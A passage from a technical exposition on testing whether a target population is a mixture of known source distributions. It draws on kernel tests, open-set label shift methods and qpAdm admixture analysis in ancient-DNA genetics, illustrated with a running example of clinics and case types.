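A new subgroup is easiest to find when the operator knows what it looks like. Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues study a target that mixes a background distribution with a share ν of a signal distribution in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2023). Using samples from both distributions, they test whether ν is zero or at least some chosen value. Their statistic is the average similarity of the target examples to the signal sample, minus their average similarity to the background sample.

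Their main application is the search for the Higgs boson, whose traces in a detector resemble those of much more common events. They used 2.6 million simulated events in total. With a target of 1,000 background and 100 signal events, their best methods reached an expected significance of five standard deviations, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery in physics. Background alone would cross that threshold about once in 3.5 million experiments.

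One of these methods, Scheffé's test, counts the target events that a classifier scores above a cut-off. Suppose 10% of background events and 60% of signal events exceed the cut-off. A sample of 1,100 background events would contain about 110 high scores, with a standard deviation of about 10. The actual target would contain about 160, five standard deviations more.

In another experiment, the unlabelled images are either all photographs from CIFAR-10 or a mixture in which one-third come from an image generator. Gerber and colleagues chose a mixture because a batch of only generated images can be too easy to detect. With 1,920 training images and a 5% significance level, a test with a trained kernel detected the generated images more often than the alternatives, including tests based on a classifier. They report the detection rates as curves, so the main result is the ranking of the methods.

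Neither experiment tests whether the target lies in the hull. If the first clinic is the background and the second is the signal, the mixture test's null hypothesis is that the target lies anywhere on the segment between them, whereas Gerber and colleagues' null hypothesis is that it lies at the background end. Their statistic measures how far along the segment the target lies, so it puts the third and fourth clinics at the same halfway point, although only the third is an exact mixture. Their theory allows the target to lie somewhat off the line, but requires larger samples in that case. A mixture test is meant to detect that distance from the line.

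The difference also affects how much target data each method needs. Gerber and colleagues find that additional simulated examples can partly make up for a shortage of target examples. This works because their statistic does not use the average similarity between pairs of target examples, which varies a lot in small samples. That average is the term c in the formula for the squared MMD gap. A mixture test can leave c out when fitting the weights, but must include it to measure the remaining gap.

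An unknown subgroup can still be easy to find if the records show which cases belong to it. Suppose 1% of the cases at a new clinic are of a fourth type that neither old clinic treats, and the rest have the third clinic's proportions. If the operator is certain that the old clinics never treat this type, one case rules out a mixture, and a sample of 160 cases has an 80% chance of including one. The MMD with a kernel that compares case types needs about 9,500 cases for the same power, because it squares the 1% surplus and compares it with the sampling error in the common types. When the old clinics are known only from samples, one case is weaker evidence. If 1,000 old records contain no case of the new type, its true rate there could still be 0.3%, and a sample of 160 cases at that rate would include at least one 38% of the time.

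The subgroup may be missing from the records. If the clinic's software has no code for the new type and staff enter it as type A, the recorded shares barely change.

Some distances can fail to detect that a familiar subgroup has grown. Key and colleagues fitted density models of increasing complexity to the velocities of 82 galaxies. Their test rejected the three simplest and accepted the more complex ones, but one accepted model put too much probability on an isolated cluster. The KSD can miss such errors because changing the sizes of well-separated clusters hardly affects the slope of the log density within each one. If the three case types formed separate clusters in the data, a KSD test could accept the fourth clinic despite its surplus of type B. The MMD does not depend on the slope and can detect the surplus with a suitable kernel.

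### Changes that a classifier's score removes

Reducing each input to a score makes a test simpler, but it hides any change among inputs with the same score. For example, an ideal classifier trained to tell which of two source clinics a patient came from keeps all the information in the data about the mixture weights. Patients with a given score look the same, on average, in every mixture of the two clinics. If they look different at the target, the target is outside the hull, but the scores may not show it.

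Suppose half the patients of every case type are over 60 at both old clinics, compared with 80% at a new clinic that has the same case shares as the third. Age does not help to distinguish the old clinics, so the ideal classifier does not use it. The scores at the new clinic fit an equal mixture exactly, even though the gap for the full records is 0.30. Recording the ages of about 22 patients would reveal the difference.

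Scheffé's test did well in the Higgs experiment even though it used only whether each score was above the cut-off. The classifier was trained on examples of the signal, so its score preserved the difference the physicists wanted to find. A mixture test has no examples of the departure in advance, and a score trained for another purpose may discard that departure.

### Estimated weights when the target is not a mixture

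When the target is a mixture, the fitted weights can be reliable. Vaz and colleagues simulated label shift in five real data sets, using 300 labelled examples and 100 to 10,000 unlabelled ones. Their nominal 95% confidence intervals for the class proportion contained the true value at least 95% of the time in every setting but one, where the rate was 94%.

The earlier table for Gaussian scores shows how misleading the weights can be. The true proportion of sick patients is always 60%, but the estimate from the average score rises from 60% by 20 percentage points for each unit of γ. At γ = 1 the estimate is 80%, and a mixture test can detect the poor fit. At γ = 2 the estimate is 100% and the fit is perfect, so the test can't detect the largest error in the table.

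*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) compared six methods of estimating class proportions under several simulated types of shift. Many methods that were robust to label shift were not necessarily robust to other shifts, and no method was robust to all of them. Two of the methods differ in what they assume stays the same. The adjusted count is the ratio estimator from earlier, applied to a classifier's yes-or-no predictions. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of positive predictions and divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged, so the correction remains valid. The probabilistic count averages the predicted probabilities over the target inputs, which is valid when the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

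The clinics illustrate the difference. Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of patients from the two old clinics, where 1% of type A, 6% of type B and 84% of type C need treatment, or 27.4% overall. It again recommends treatment only for type C, so its true-positive rate is 92% and its false-positive rate is 6.6%. One target below is the fourth clinic, where each case type needs treatment at the same rate as in the old clinics. The other is a population where the proportion needing treatment doubles but the mix of case types within each class stays the same.

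| Target | True proportion needing treatment | Adjusted count | Probabilistic count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth clinic (covariate shift) | 23.8% | 21.5% | 23.8% |
| Doubled proportion (label shift) | 54.8% | 54.8% | 46.4% |

Each method is exact under its own assumption and wrong under the other's. A mixture test with the two classes as sources can show that the adjusted count is unreliable at the fourth clinic. The closest mixture of patients who need treatment and patients who don't differs from the clinic's case shares by 0.08 in total variation. If the class distributions are known, the test needs about 220 target cases to detect this gap with 80% power. The classifier's recommendations alone would not reveal the gap, because they are only one yes-or-no measurement.

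González and colleagues also examine local covariate shift, in which only some regions of the inputs become more or less common. In their example, one of two subgroups within the positive class grows while the negative class keeps its distribution. To see the effect on the weights, suppose a classifier detects 90% of patients with obvious disease and 50% of those with mild disease, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If the training data contain equal numbers of obvious and mild cases, the true-positive rate in training is 70%. If half the target patients are sick, and four fifths of those have obvious disease, the classifier flags 46% of the target, and the adjusted count gives 60% sick instead of 50%. Treating obvious and mild disease as separate sources would make the target a mixture again, but estimating their proportions would require at least one more measurement, and testing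 the fit would require another.

Another of the compared methods, DyS, is even closer to the mixture test. It finds the mixture of positive and negative examples whose score distribution is nearest to the target's, and returns the weight on the positives as the estimated proportion. A mixture test would use the remaining distance between the two distributions, so an operator who already runs DyS could test the fit by keeping that distance and setting a threshold with a bootstrap.

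## What the unexplained part of the data shows

When a mixture test rejects, the residual shows where the fit fails. For the fourth clinic, the residual against the equal mixture is (−0.05, +0.10, −0.05), so the largest mismatch is in type B. Images and long records have no short list of categories to compare, so the operator needs a score that measures, for each record, how much the target exceeds the mixture among similar records.

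### Scoring records by their excess

For the MMD, this score is the witness function. If Y is a random target record, Xᵢ a random record from source i and wᵢ the fitted weights, it is

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}\,K(x,Y) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\,K(x,X_i).$$

The score of a record x is its average similarity to the target's records minus its average similarity to the mixture's records. With the kernel that only compares case types, the score equals the residual, which is 0.10 for every type-B patient at the fourth clinic and −0.05 for everyone else. The average score in the target minus the average score in the mixture equals the squared gap. Here the averages are 0.010 and −0.005, and their difference is the 0.015 found earlier.

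The operator can choose records to inspect by fitting the weights and computing the score from half of the target data, then ranking the records in the other half by that score. The split matters because some group will always look too common by chance. If 1,000 records fall into 100 equally common categories, each category will have ten records on average, but the fullest will typically have about 18 even when the mixture fits exactly. That category will not usually have the same surplus in the other half.

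Reading high-scoring source records next to high-scoring target records shows whether the target's records look different or are just more numerous. Where the score is strongly negative, the target has too few records, so most of the examples to read are in the sources.

A classifier trained to tell target records from source records gives another ranking. For a mixture test, the operator would first resample the source records in the fitted proportions. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, note that with unlimited data the classifier's ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of a record's target probability to its source probability. The witness function measures the difference between these probabilities. If 1% of the fourth clinic's patients had a case type that no source had ever recorded, the ratio for that type would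 be infinite, so the classifier would rank it first. The witness function would give it a score of only 0.01 and rank type B first. An operator looking for rare new cases should therefore use the classifier as well as the witness function.

### How much of the target the sources can supply

The residual compares the target with a complete mixture. One can also ask how much of the target could consist of source patients at all. Give each source a weight νᵢ, without requiring the weights to sum to one, and require the weighted sources to fit underneath the target. Katz-Samuels and Scott (2016), in *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models*, define the largest total weight for which this is possible. The unexplained share is what remains:

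$$u = 1 - \max\Bigl\{\sum_i \nu_i \;:\; \nu_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i \nu_i P_i(x) \le Q(x) \text{ for every } x\Bigr\}.$$

For the fourth clinic, the three case types give three constraints:

$$0.6\nu_1 + 0.2\nu_2 \le 0.35, \qquad 0.3\nu_1 + 0.3\nu_2 \le 0.40, \qquad 0.1\nu_1 + 0.5\nu_2 \le 0.25.$$

Adding the constraints for types A and C gives 0.7(ν₁ + ν₂) ≤ 0.60, so the old clinics can supply at most 6/7 of the patients. The weights 25/56 and 23/56 reach this limit and account for all the patients of types A and C. They also account for about 0.257 (0.3 × 6/7) of the 0.40 that is type B. The remaining 1/7 of the patients, about 14.3%, are all type B.

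The gap is only 0.10 because it measures how much of the target would have to change to make it a mixture. Suppose the clinic replaced the unexplained seventh with patients drawn from the fitted mixture. Three in ten of the replacements would be type B again, so only 70% of the seventh would change, and 0.7 × 1/7 is 0.10. In general, if the target draws a share 1 − u from a mixture M and a share u from a remainder G, its total variation distance from M is u times the distance between G and M. The gap is therefore never larger than the unexplained share.

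The unexplained share can be much larger than the gap. Suppose 1% of patients at both old clinics have a fourth case type, and a new clinic has no such patients but otherwise matches the third clinic. The gap is only 0.01, but the unexplained share is 100%, because any contribution from either old clinic would include some of the fourth type. Even if 1% of the new clinic's patients did have this type, a sample of 200 would include none of them 13% of the time. The estimate is therefore unreliable when it depends on a single rare category.

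A more robust calculation uses one large group of records, chosen in advance or on separate data. Let a be the group's share of the target and b its largest share at any source. If the sources supply a total share s of the target, they put at least s(1 − b) outside the group, where the target has only 1 − a. This gives

$$u \ge 1 - \frac{1-a}{1-b} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

With type B as the group, the bound is 0.10/0.70, which is again 1/7. Sampling error lowers the bound the data can support. If the old clinics' shares are known and 40% of 200 target patients are type B, the lower 95% limit for a is 34.3%, so the data support an unexplained share of at least 6%. With 2,000 patients, this minimum rises to nearly 12%.

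None of this identifies which patients are new. Of every 100 patients at the fourth clinic, 40 are type B, and the sources can account for nearly 26 of them. A reviewer who reads 20 type-B records should expect about seven to belong to the unexplained remainder, but can't tell which ones from the case type.

Katz-Samuels and Scott point out that different remainders can be left when the sources explain as much of the target as possible. Suppose one source treats patients of types A and B equally often, another treats types A and C equally often, and the target has shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Half of each source's patients are type A, but only 40% of the target's are, so the sources can account for at most 80% of the target. Taking 60% from the first source and 20% from the second leaves only type C, while reversing the weights leaves only type B. A fifth of the target is unexplained either way,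 but these data do not determine which types of patient it contains.

### When the new component resembles the sources

The unexplained share is a lower limit on the true share of a new component. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, show why the data alone cannot give more. Take any description of the target as known components plus a new one with share π. Multiply every known share by some ρ between 0 and 1, and count the patients removed in this way as part of the new component. The target distribution stays the same, but the new component now has the share

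$$\pi^* = 1 - \rho(1-\pi).$$

Starting from a new share of 1/7 at the fourth clinic, a ρ of 0.875 gives a new share of 25%. A referral service with case shares (0.175, 0.70, 0.125) could therefore be supplying a quarter of the patients. Three sevenths of the service's patients would look exactly like the mixture of old patients, so they are counted as coming from the old clinics. The true new share could be anything from 1/7 to the whole clinic.

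Ruling this out requires assuming that the new component contains no portion of any source mixture. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) calls a distribution irreducible if it contains no portion of another, though the two may still overlap. If a source and the new component are Gaussian with different means, the condition holds when the source is at least as spread out as the new component and fails when the new component is wider. For example, if the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the new group has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, about 26% of the new group counts as source patients.

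With several sources, a new component can go undetected even if it contains no portion of any mixture of the sources. Suppose half of a target's patients come from a source that treats only type A and the other half from an unknown clinic that treats only type C. If another source treats A and C equally often, the target looks identical to that source, and the unexplained share is zero. Sanderson and Scott therefore require that no mixture of the other components, including the new one, contains a portion of any given source. This holds if each component produces some inputs that no other component can. Their example is handwritten digits, where a very clearly written 7 could not be any other digit.

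### Estimating the share one source at a time

The largest share of a single source P that fits underneath the target Q is the smallest value of Q(x)/P(x). Sanderson and Scott estimate this value without estimating either distribution. They train a classifier to tell target records from source records, then lower its threshold until it flags every record as target. The ROC curve plots the fraction of target records flagged against the fraction of source records flagged. The last records flagged are those most typical of the source, so the slope at the end of the curve equals the smallest ratio. When the fourth clinic is the target and the first is the source, a good classifier flags type C, then B, then A. Flagging type A adds the last 35% of target records and the last 60% of source records, so the slope is 0.35/0.60, or 0.583.

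They repeat this for every known class and assign whatever is left to the new one. If the classes overlap too much, separate fits can count the same patients twice. Fitted separately, the first clinic could account for up to 58.3% of the fourth clinic's patients, and the second for up to 50%. These add up to 108.3%, leaving an impossible −8.3% for the new component. The condition on mixtures excludes such cases, and the joint calculation that gave 6/7 avoids the double counting.

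Sanderson and Scott tested the estimator on 13 two-class data sets and five with more classes, varying one class from 1% to 99% of the test data. When every class had training data, allowing for an extra class made the estimates somewhat less accurate. On the two-class data, the summed absolute error in the proportions averaged 0.188, compared with 0.104 for a method that fits the nearest mixture of the known classes. When they withheld one class, the errors of the methods that assumed no new class rose linearly as that class grew, while their estimator adapted to it. They also built intervals meant to contain the true proportion at least 90% of the time. The intervals did so on average, but for the smallest data set, with 109 training and 33 test examples, they contained it only 82% of the time.

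### Known classes and one new class

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies label shift in which the sources are classes and the target may also contain one new class. It proves that the proportions can be identified only if some region of the inputs contains none of the new class and the known classes can be told apart within it by their distributions. This condition is not sufficient, because different assumptions about the new class can each satisfy it and give different proportions. In the example with an unexplained fifth, types A and B form such a region if the new component is all type C, and types A and C form one if it is all type B.

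They give two sufficient conditions. Either every known class has some inputs that no other class produces, or the new class shares no inputs with the known classes and the known classes' distributions are linearly independent.

Even then, estimating each class separately can make the new class's estimated share badly wrong, because each estimate for a known class tends to be slightly too high and the errors are all subtracted from the new class. With 50 known classes, overestimating each by half a percentage point lowers the new class's estimated share by 25 points. PULSE, the method of Garg and colleagues, uses the separate estimates only for the relative proportions of the known classes. It resamples the source data in those proportions, then estimates the new share from a single comparison with the target. Garg and colleagues simulated open-set label shift in seven data sets, with new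 classes making up between 22% and 64% of the target. The table gives the average error in the estimated new share, in percentage points.

| Data set | PULSE | Separate fit for each class | Classifier of source against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.8 | 3.6 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 7.8 | 29.8 | 4.6 |
| Entity30 (images) | 5.4 | 39.4 | 13.5 |
| Newsgroups-20 (text) | 6.1 | 37.3 | 17.6 |
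| Tabula Muris (cells) | 5.8 | 30.7 | 7.1 |
| BreakHis (tumour images) | 5.4 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| DermNet (skin images) | 4.3 | 31.3 | 8.3 |

PULSE had the smallest error on six of the seven simulations. The plain classifier did better on CIFAR-100, although it doesn't correct for changes among the known classes. All seven simulations kept the known classes unchanged, as the method assumes.

Liu and colleagues drop the requirement that some inputs belong to only one class, which Gaussian classes, for example, do not meet. Instead they assume that every class density, including the new one, has the form

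$$f_k(x) = f_0(x)\exp\bigl(\alpha_k + \beta_k^{\top}\phi(x)\bigr),$$

where f₀ is an unspecified density shared by all classes and φ is a list of features that the operator chooses. The new class may then overlap the known ones, because the formula restricts what it can look like. In 1,000 simulations with three known Gaussian classes and a new one making up 40% of the target, the typical error in the new share was 4 percentage points, against about 10 for PULSE. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true proportions between 93% and 95% of the time. The simulated data satisfied the formula exactly, so these results do not show what happens when it is wrong.

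Liu and colleagues also used real data on 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges. They left the most expensive range out of the training data, and it made up 40% of the target. They estimated its share at 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE's estimate was slightly closer, at 38.8%, but its estimates for the three known ranges were 11.2%, 13.3% and 36.8%, when each made up 20%. Liu and colleagues' estimates for those ranges were all within 1.2 points of the true share. An accurate estimate of the unexplained share can therefore come with poor estimates of the source weights. Liu and colleagues' theory also assumes that the new class has a positive share, so their method estimates how large a new class is but does not test whether there is one.

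### When the known classes change as well

Chaudhari and colleagues allow the known classes to change, which they call background shift, while a new class appears. They prove that the first of Garg and colleagues' sufficient conditions is not enough in this setting. For a given algorithm, there are cases that meet the condition where it does no better than chance, even though a perfect classifier exists. One cannot tell from the inputs alone whether a surplus is a new class or a known class whose make-up has changed.

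They themselves assume that the new class shares no inputs with the known ones, and that every known-class input in the target could also have occurred in the source data. With case types as the inputs, the fourth clinic's surplus must then be a change among known patients, because both old clinics treat type B, and the share of new patients is zero. Under open-set label shift, with the two clinics as the known classes, the same surplus means that at least 1/7 of the patients are new.

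CoLOR, a method by Chaudhari and colleagues, trains a detector to flag as many target records as possible while flagging no more than 1% of source records. In one experiment, the known classes were indoor scenes, whose subtypes changed in proportion between source and target. Outdoor scenes were the new class and made up about 7% of the target. The researchers measured detection by average precision, which is 1 if every new image ranks above every known one and about 0.07 if the ranking is random.

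| Method | Known classes unchanged | Known classes also shifted |
|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Classifier of source against target | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The classifier's ranking was perfect until the known scenes changed, after which it confused them with the new ones. CoLOR performed much better in this case, but its average precision was only 0.33 on CIFAR-100 and 0.54 on product reviews. Many of the records it flags in such data would not be new.

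### Five explanations of one failed fit

A new component is only one possible explanation for a surplus. Each of the following would produce exactly the shares observed at the fourth clinic (0.35, 0.40, 0.25).

| Explanation | What could have happened | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | Half the patients come from an unrecorded clinic with shares (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and a quarter from each old clinic | Patients' origins, and records from the suspected source |
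| Changed class | A tenth of the patients have a disease that used to appear equally often as type A or C and now appears as type B | Diagnoses for target patients |
| Measurement change | The software records one in eight type-A cases and one in six type-C cases as type B | The same cases recorded by both systems |
| Drifted source | The first clinic's shares have moved to (0.5, 0.5, 0) since it supplied data | Recent records from the old clinics |
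| Too few source records | The second clinic's true shares are (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), but a sample of ten happened to show (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | More records from the second clinic |

In the last four rows, the patients come equally from the districts of the two old clinics. The same residual and unexplained share fit every row, so more records from the fourth clinic would not help distinguish between the rows.

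A shortage of source records is the easiest explanation to check. If half of the second clinic's patients are type B, a random sample of ten will include three or fewer type-B patients 17% of the time. A bootstrap that also resamples the sources accounts for this sampling error, so the problem mainly affects tests that treat small samples as exact. Another 400 records from the same period would reduce the standard error of the type-B share to about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 30% from 50%.

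The operator can detect drift by running an ordinary two-sample test on old and recent records from the same source. In the example, type B at the first clinic has risen from 30% to 50%, and a comparison of 100 old records with 100 new ones would detect this about 83% of the time. If a source has drifted, refitting with recent records may remove the gap. The operator would also need to measure the model's error rate at that source again, because the old estimate was based on the earlier mix of patients.

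Testing for a measurement change requires paired data, meaning the same records coded both ways. If the software is responsible, a quarter of the fourth clinic's type-B records are really type A or C, so staff who re-code 40 of them by the old clinics' rules would change about ten. They should also re-code some of the old clinics' records to measure how often two coders disagree even when nothing has changed.

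The operator should do this check before concluding that a class has changed. If diagnoses are available for the target patients, the operator can compare records within each disease using the shuffling test of Maia Polo and colleagues, described earlier. But faulty software also changes how patients with a given disease appear in the records, so the test can find a difference even when the disease itself has not changed.

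If a source seems to be missing, the operator can add the suspected source and refit. With only three case types, a good fit afterwards is weak evidence for that source, because many others would also produce an exact fit. For example, a clinic that treats only type B would do so with a weight of 1/7. With more detailed records, a wrong source is less likely to fit by accident. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) treats a simpler version of the problem, in which one distribution describes uncontaminated data and labelled examples of the suspected contaminant are available. It tests specifically for a positive share of that contaminant. In a mixture test, the operator should similarly check whether the added source needs a weight above zero, using target records other than those that suggested the source.

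### Whether two targets share an unknown component

A second target that fails the test can narrow the possibilities. If two new clinics have the same unknown component, a common cause is more likely, such as one unrecorded district that sends patients to both. If their unknown components differ, a single new source cannot explain both failures.

Suppose the known part of each clinic is the equal mixture, and a fifth clinic has shares (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). Its residual is (−0.10, +0.20, −0.10), twice the fourth clinic's. A component with shares (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) would explain both clinics if it supplied a quarter of the patients at the fourth and half at the fifth. The clinics would then differ only in how much of it they contain. *Tests on components of density mixtures* (2009) makes the same point with simulated populations whose histograms look quite different although their components are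 identical, and it proposes a statistic for deciding such cases.

Formal tests usually start from one known distribution G and an unknown component F with share p, so that the target is L = (1 − p)G + pF. For any candidate p, solving for F gives

$$F = \frac{L - (1-p)G}{p}.$$

A test can do this for two targets, choose the two values of p that bring the recovered components closest together, and reject if the remaining distance is too large. The mixture test uses the same principle, but with an unknown target instead of an unknown component. Milhaud, Pommeret and colleagues used this framework in *Two-sample contamination model test* (2024) to test whether excess mortality after COVID-19 had the same profile in pairs of European countries. An earlier version, *Semiparametric two-sample mixture components comparison test* (2020), reports that the test remained robust on mortality data in which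 the unknown component was only a small percentage of the population. Their *Contamination-source based K-sample clustering* (2024) extends the idea to grouping many populations by their unknown component.

The R package admix implements these tests. Its documentation on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, includes an example with three simulated samples of 400 to 600 observations. The unknown component is the same in all three, with shares of 24%, 40% and 53%, and the test correctly does not reject the hypothesis that it is the same. However, the example uses only eight simulations to set the threshold, far too few for real use. In another example, two samples also share their unknown component, but the test rejects at the 5% level with a p-value of 0.038, although the accompanying text reports the opposite. A correct test produces such a false alarm once in 20 times, so a single rejection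 is not strong evidence that two clinics have different problems.

The unknown component's properties can also be tested. *Testing independence in contamination models* (2026) examines whether two measurements are independent within it. They were independent in an application to spam filtering, where the known source is an archive of legitimate emails, but not in two applications to gene expression. A clinic could use this kind of test to check a specific theory about the new patients, such as that two symptoms occur together among them.

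These methods assume that the known part of each target is fixed. If the weights on the old clinics can differ between targets, data on three case types are little help in telling whether two targets share an unknown component. Mixtures of the old clinics have between 0.4 and 6 type-A patients for every type-C patient. Any two clinics within that range that have more than 30% type B could share a component consisting only of type B. The operator needs more detailed records and a test that refits the weights on the old clinics for each target. Even a convincing match does not rule out some of the explanations, since two clinics that installed the same faulty software would also share an unknown component.

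## Population genetics: a mixture test in regular use

Geneticists who study ancient DNA often hypothesize that a population arose by admixture, meaning that two or more earlier populations met and had children together. Since 2015, they have tested such hypotheses with a program called qpAdm. The user names a target population and a few source populations, and the program tests whether the target's ancestry could be a mixture of theirs. Researchers have applied it to many real populations, and several teams have used simulations to find out when it gives wrong answers.

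### From allele frequencies to a p-value

At many sites in the genome, people carry one of two variants, or alleles. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of that site in a population. Suppose 40% of a new population's ancestry comes from a source where an allele has a frequency of 0.70, and 60% from a source where its frequency is 0.20. The expected frequency in the new population is the weighted average, 0.40. Williams and Huber (2025), in *The genomic footprints of migration*, describe admixed populations as weighted averages of this kind, with the same expected weights at every site.

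A direct comparison of frequencies would eventually reject almost every real population. Allele frequencies change by chance from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift, so a population moves away from the weighted average after it forms. But drift raises the frequency at some sites and lowers it at others, with no regard to how other populations differ. The f₄-statistic makes use of this:

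$$f_4(T,S;R_1,R_2) = \text{average over sites of } (p_T-p_S)(p_{R_1}-p_{R_2}),$$

where each p is an allele frequency, T is the target and S is a source. R₁ and R₂ are reference populations, which are outside the proposed mixture but more closely related to some sources than to others. The statistic is positive if the target tends to have higher frequencies than the source at the sites where R₁ has higher frequencies than R₂. Drift in the target alone adds to some terms and subtracts from others, so it averages out over many sites. If the target is a mixture with weights wᵢ, then apart from sampling error

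$$\sum_i w_i\, f_4(T,S_i;R_1,R_j) = 0 \quad \text{for every reference } R_j, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The program applies this in four steps:

1. Compute the f₄-statistics and arrange them in a matrix, with one row for each source and one column for each reference paired with R₁.
2. Find the weights, summing to one, that bring the weighted sum of the rows as close to zero as possible, allowing for the sampling error of each statistic.
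3. Compare this fit with a model in which the target's statistics can take any values. A likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value, and a small one rejects the mixture.
4. Check that the estimated weights lie between 0 and 1.

The invented statistics below are for two sources and three references.

| Reference pair | Statistic with first source | Statistic with second source | Weight on first source that gives zero |
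|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ and R₂ | −0.004 | 0.004 | 50% |
| R₁ and R₃ | 0.003 | −0.001 | 25% |

Judging whether the two solutions differ by more than chance requires an estimate of the sampling errors. People inherit neighbouring sites together, so the sites are not independent observations. The program therefore divides the genome into blocks, leaves out one block at a time and measures how much the statistics change. This procedure, the block jackknife, allows a p-value even for a single person, because one person's genome combines DNA from many ancestors.

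In *Assessing the performance of qpAdm* (2021), Harney, Patterson and colleagues modelled the Uyghurs as a mixture of populations related to the French and the Han. An earlier analysis had used only two references, which give one equation for one unknown weight, so they added a third to make the fit testable. The estimated weights were again about 47% and 53%.

### Why the weights need a separate check

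The first three steps allow negative weights, so with two sources the p-value tests whether the target lies anywhere on the line through them. Only the fourth step requires the target to lie on the segment between them, which is the hull. The earlier target with weights of 0.875, 0.625 and −0.5 on three clinics would pass the first three steps and fail the fourth.

Harney and colleagues simulated a row of populations that exchanged migrants with their neighbours. When they modelled the first population as a mixture of the second and third, the estimated weight on the second was around 2, which makes the weight on the third around −1. These weights place the first population beyond the second, on the side away from the third, which is where it was in the simulation.

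Allowing negative weights avoids the problem described earlier, in which a true weight of zero changes the correct threshold for the p-value. But if a source contributed nothing to the target, sampling error will make its estimated weight negative about half the time, so a rule in the fourth step that discards every model with a negative estimate will often discard a correct one.

Williams, Flegontov and colleagues (2024), in *Testing times*, measured how much the check contributes. They simulated 5,000 versions of a simple history in which one target had two true sources. For each version, they tested six candidate sources singly and in pairs, which gave 21 models. The averages below are for versions with little genetic difference between populations and a mixture within the last 100 generations.

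| Rule for accepting a model | Wrong models accepted | Accepted models that were wrong | Simulations in which only the true model passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value of at least 0.05 | 27.5% | 84.1% | 0% |
| Same, with weights between 0 and 1 | 9.8% | 57.4% | 14.8% |
| Same, with weights at least two standard errors inside that range | 6.0% | 61.0% | 14.3% |

Without the check on the weights, the test never singled out the true model. The strictest rule accepted the fewest wrong models, but it also rejected the true model more often, so a larger share of the models it accepted were wrong.

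The strictest rule suits a geneticist who wants evidence that every named source contributed. An operator who only wants to know whether a target is in the hull has no reason to reject a weight near zero. The operator should count a weight against the mixture only if it is negative by more than sampling error would explain.

### Simulations with a known history

Harney and colleagues simulated the genomes of 16 populations whose history included two admixture events. The target, population 14, took half its ancestry from a close relative of population 5 and half from a close relative of population 9. The model used populations 5 and 9 as sources and five others as references.

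They ran this correct model on 5,000 simulated data sets. If a test is well calibrated, the p-values of a true model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% fall below 0.05. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the whole distribution found no significant departure from an even spread (P = 0.644). The estimated weights were also accurate, with an average standard error of 0.9 percentage points when the true proportion varied from 0 to 100%.

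Models with a wrong source did not always fail. Populations 1 to 4 are close relatives of population 5, and models that used one of them in its place often had p-values above 0.05. Only one of the five references, population 0, was more closely related to some of these candidates than to others. When Harney and colleagues removed it, all five candidates fitted equally well, and their p-values were spread evenly, as they would be if each model were true. Models that used population 11, a much more distant source, failed every time with the full set of references.

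Harney and colleagues advise against choosing the model with the highest p-value, because the true model ranked first in only 48% of the data sets. Williams and Huber are more favourable to ranking models by p-value when the DNA data are of high quality, because in later simulations models closer to the truth tended to have higher p-values. This tendency can help to rank candidate models, but the top-ranked model may still be wrong.

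Harney and colleagues explain the logic with a coin. If the possible probabilities of heads are divided into ten equal ranges, 64 heads in 100 flips rule out all but the three between 0.5 and 0.8. With 646 heads in 1,000 flips, only the range from 0.6 to 0.7 remains. Passing the test means only that the data collected so far do not reject the model, and weak data fail to reject many models. When each simulated population had only one or two people and 75% of the sites were missing, qpAdm could not distinguish the best model from worse ones.

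A model with unnecessary sources can also pass. Population 6 has no admixture in its history and forms a pair with population 5. A model with population 5 as the only source fitted in 95% of cases, but models that mixed population 5 with almost any other population also often fitted, with nearly all the weight on population 5. Harney and colleagues therefore recommend testing every single-source model before trying two sources.

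### Choosing and rotating the references

A fixed set of references can fail to distinguish the true source from its relatives. In 20 simulations with the five original references, the true model passed 19 times. But a model with population 8 in place of population 9 also passed in 90% of the simulations, because each reference is equally related to both populations.

Harney and colleagues compared this with a rotating design, in which every candidate that is not a source in the current model becomes a reference. When a model uses populations 5 and 8 as sources, population 9 is a reference. The target shares ancestry with population 9 that neither source can supply, so the model fails. In the simulations, rotation rejected every model except the true one. When they removed population 5 from the data, models with its relatives passed again. Rotation can therefore identify the best available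 sources, but a better one may be found later. New ancient DNA has already led researchers to revise accepted models for the Levant and Sardinia.

Adding too many references can make the test reject a true mixture. Harney and colleagues added references one at a time to a correct model, going from 5 to 114. In all ten repetitions the p-value eventually fell below 0.05, in some cases after only about 30 additions. The test has to estimate how the errors in all the f₄-statistics are correlated, and these estimates become unreliable when there are too many statistics for the amount of data.

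The named sources are usually relatives of the true ones, so qpAdm also assumes that no reference has exchanged migrants with a named source since that source separated from the true one. When Harney and colleagues broke this assumption by adding later migration from a reference into population 9, a named source, the estimated weights were wrong, and the error grew with the amount of migration. Removing that reference reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Migration before the separation did not cause this error, because the true source had inherited its effects too.

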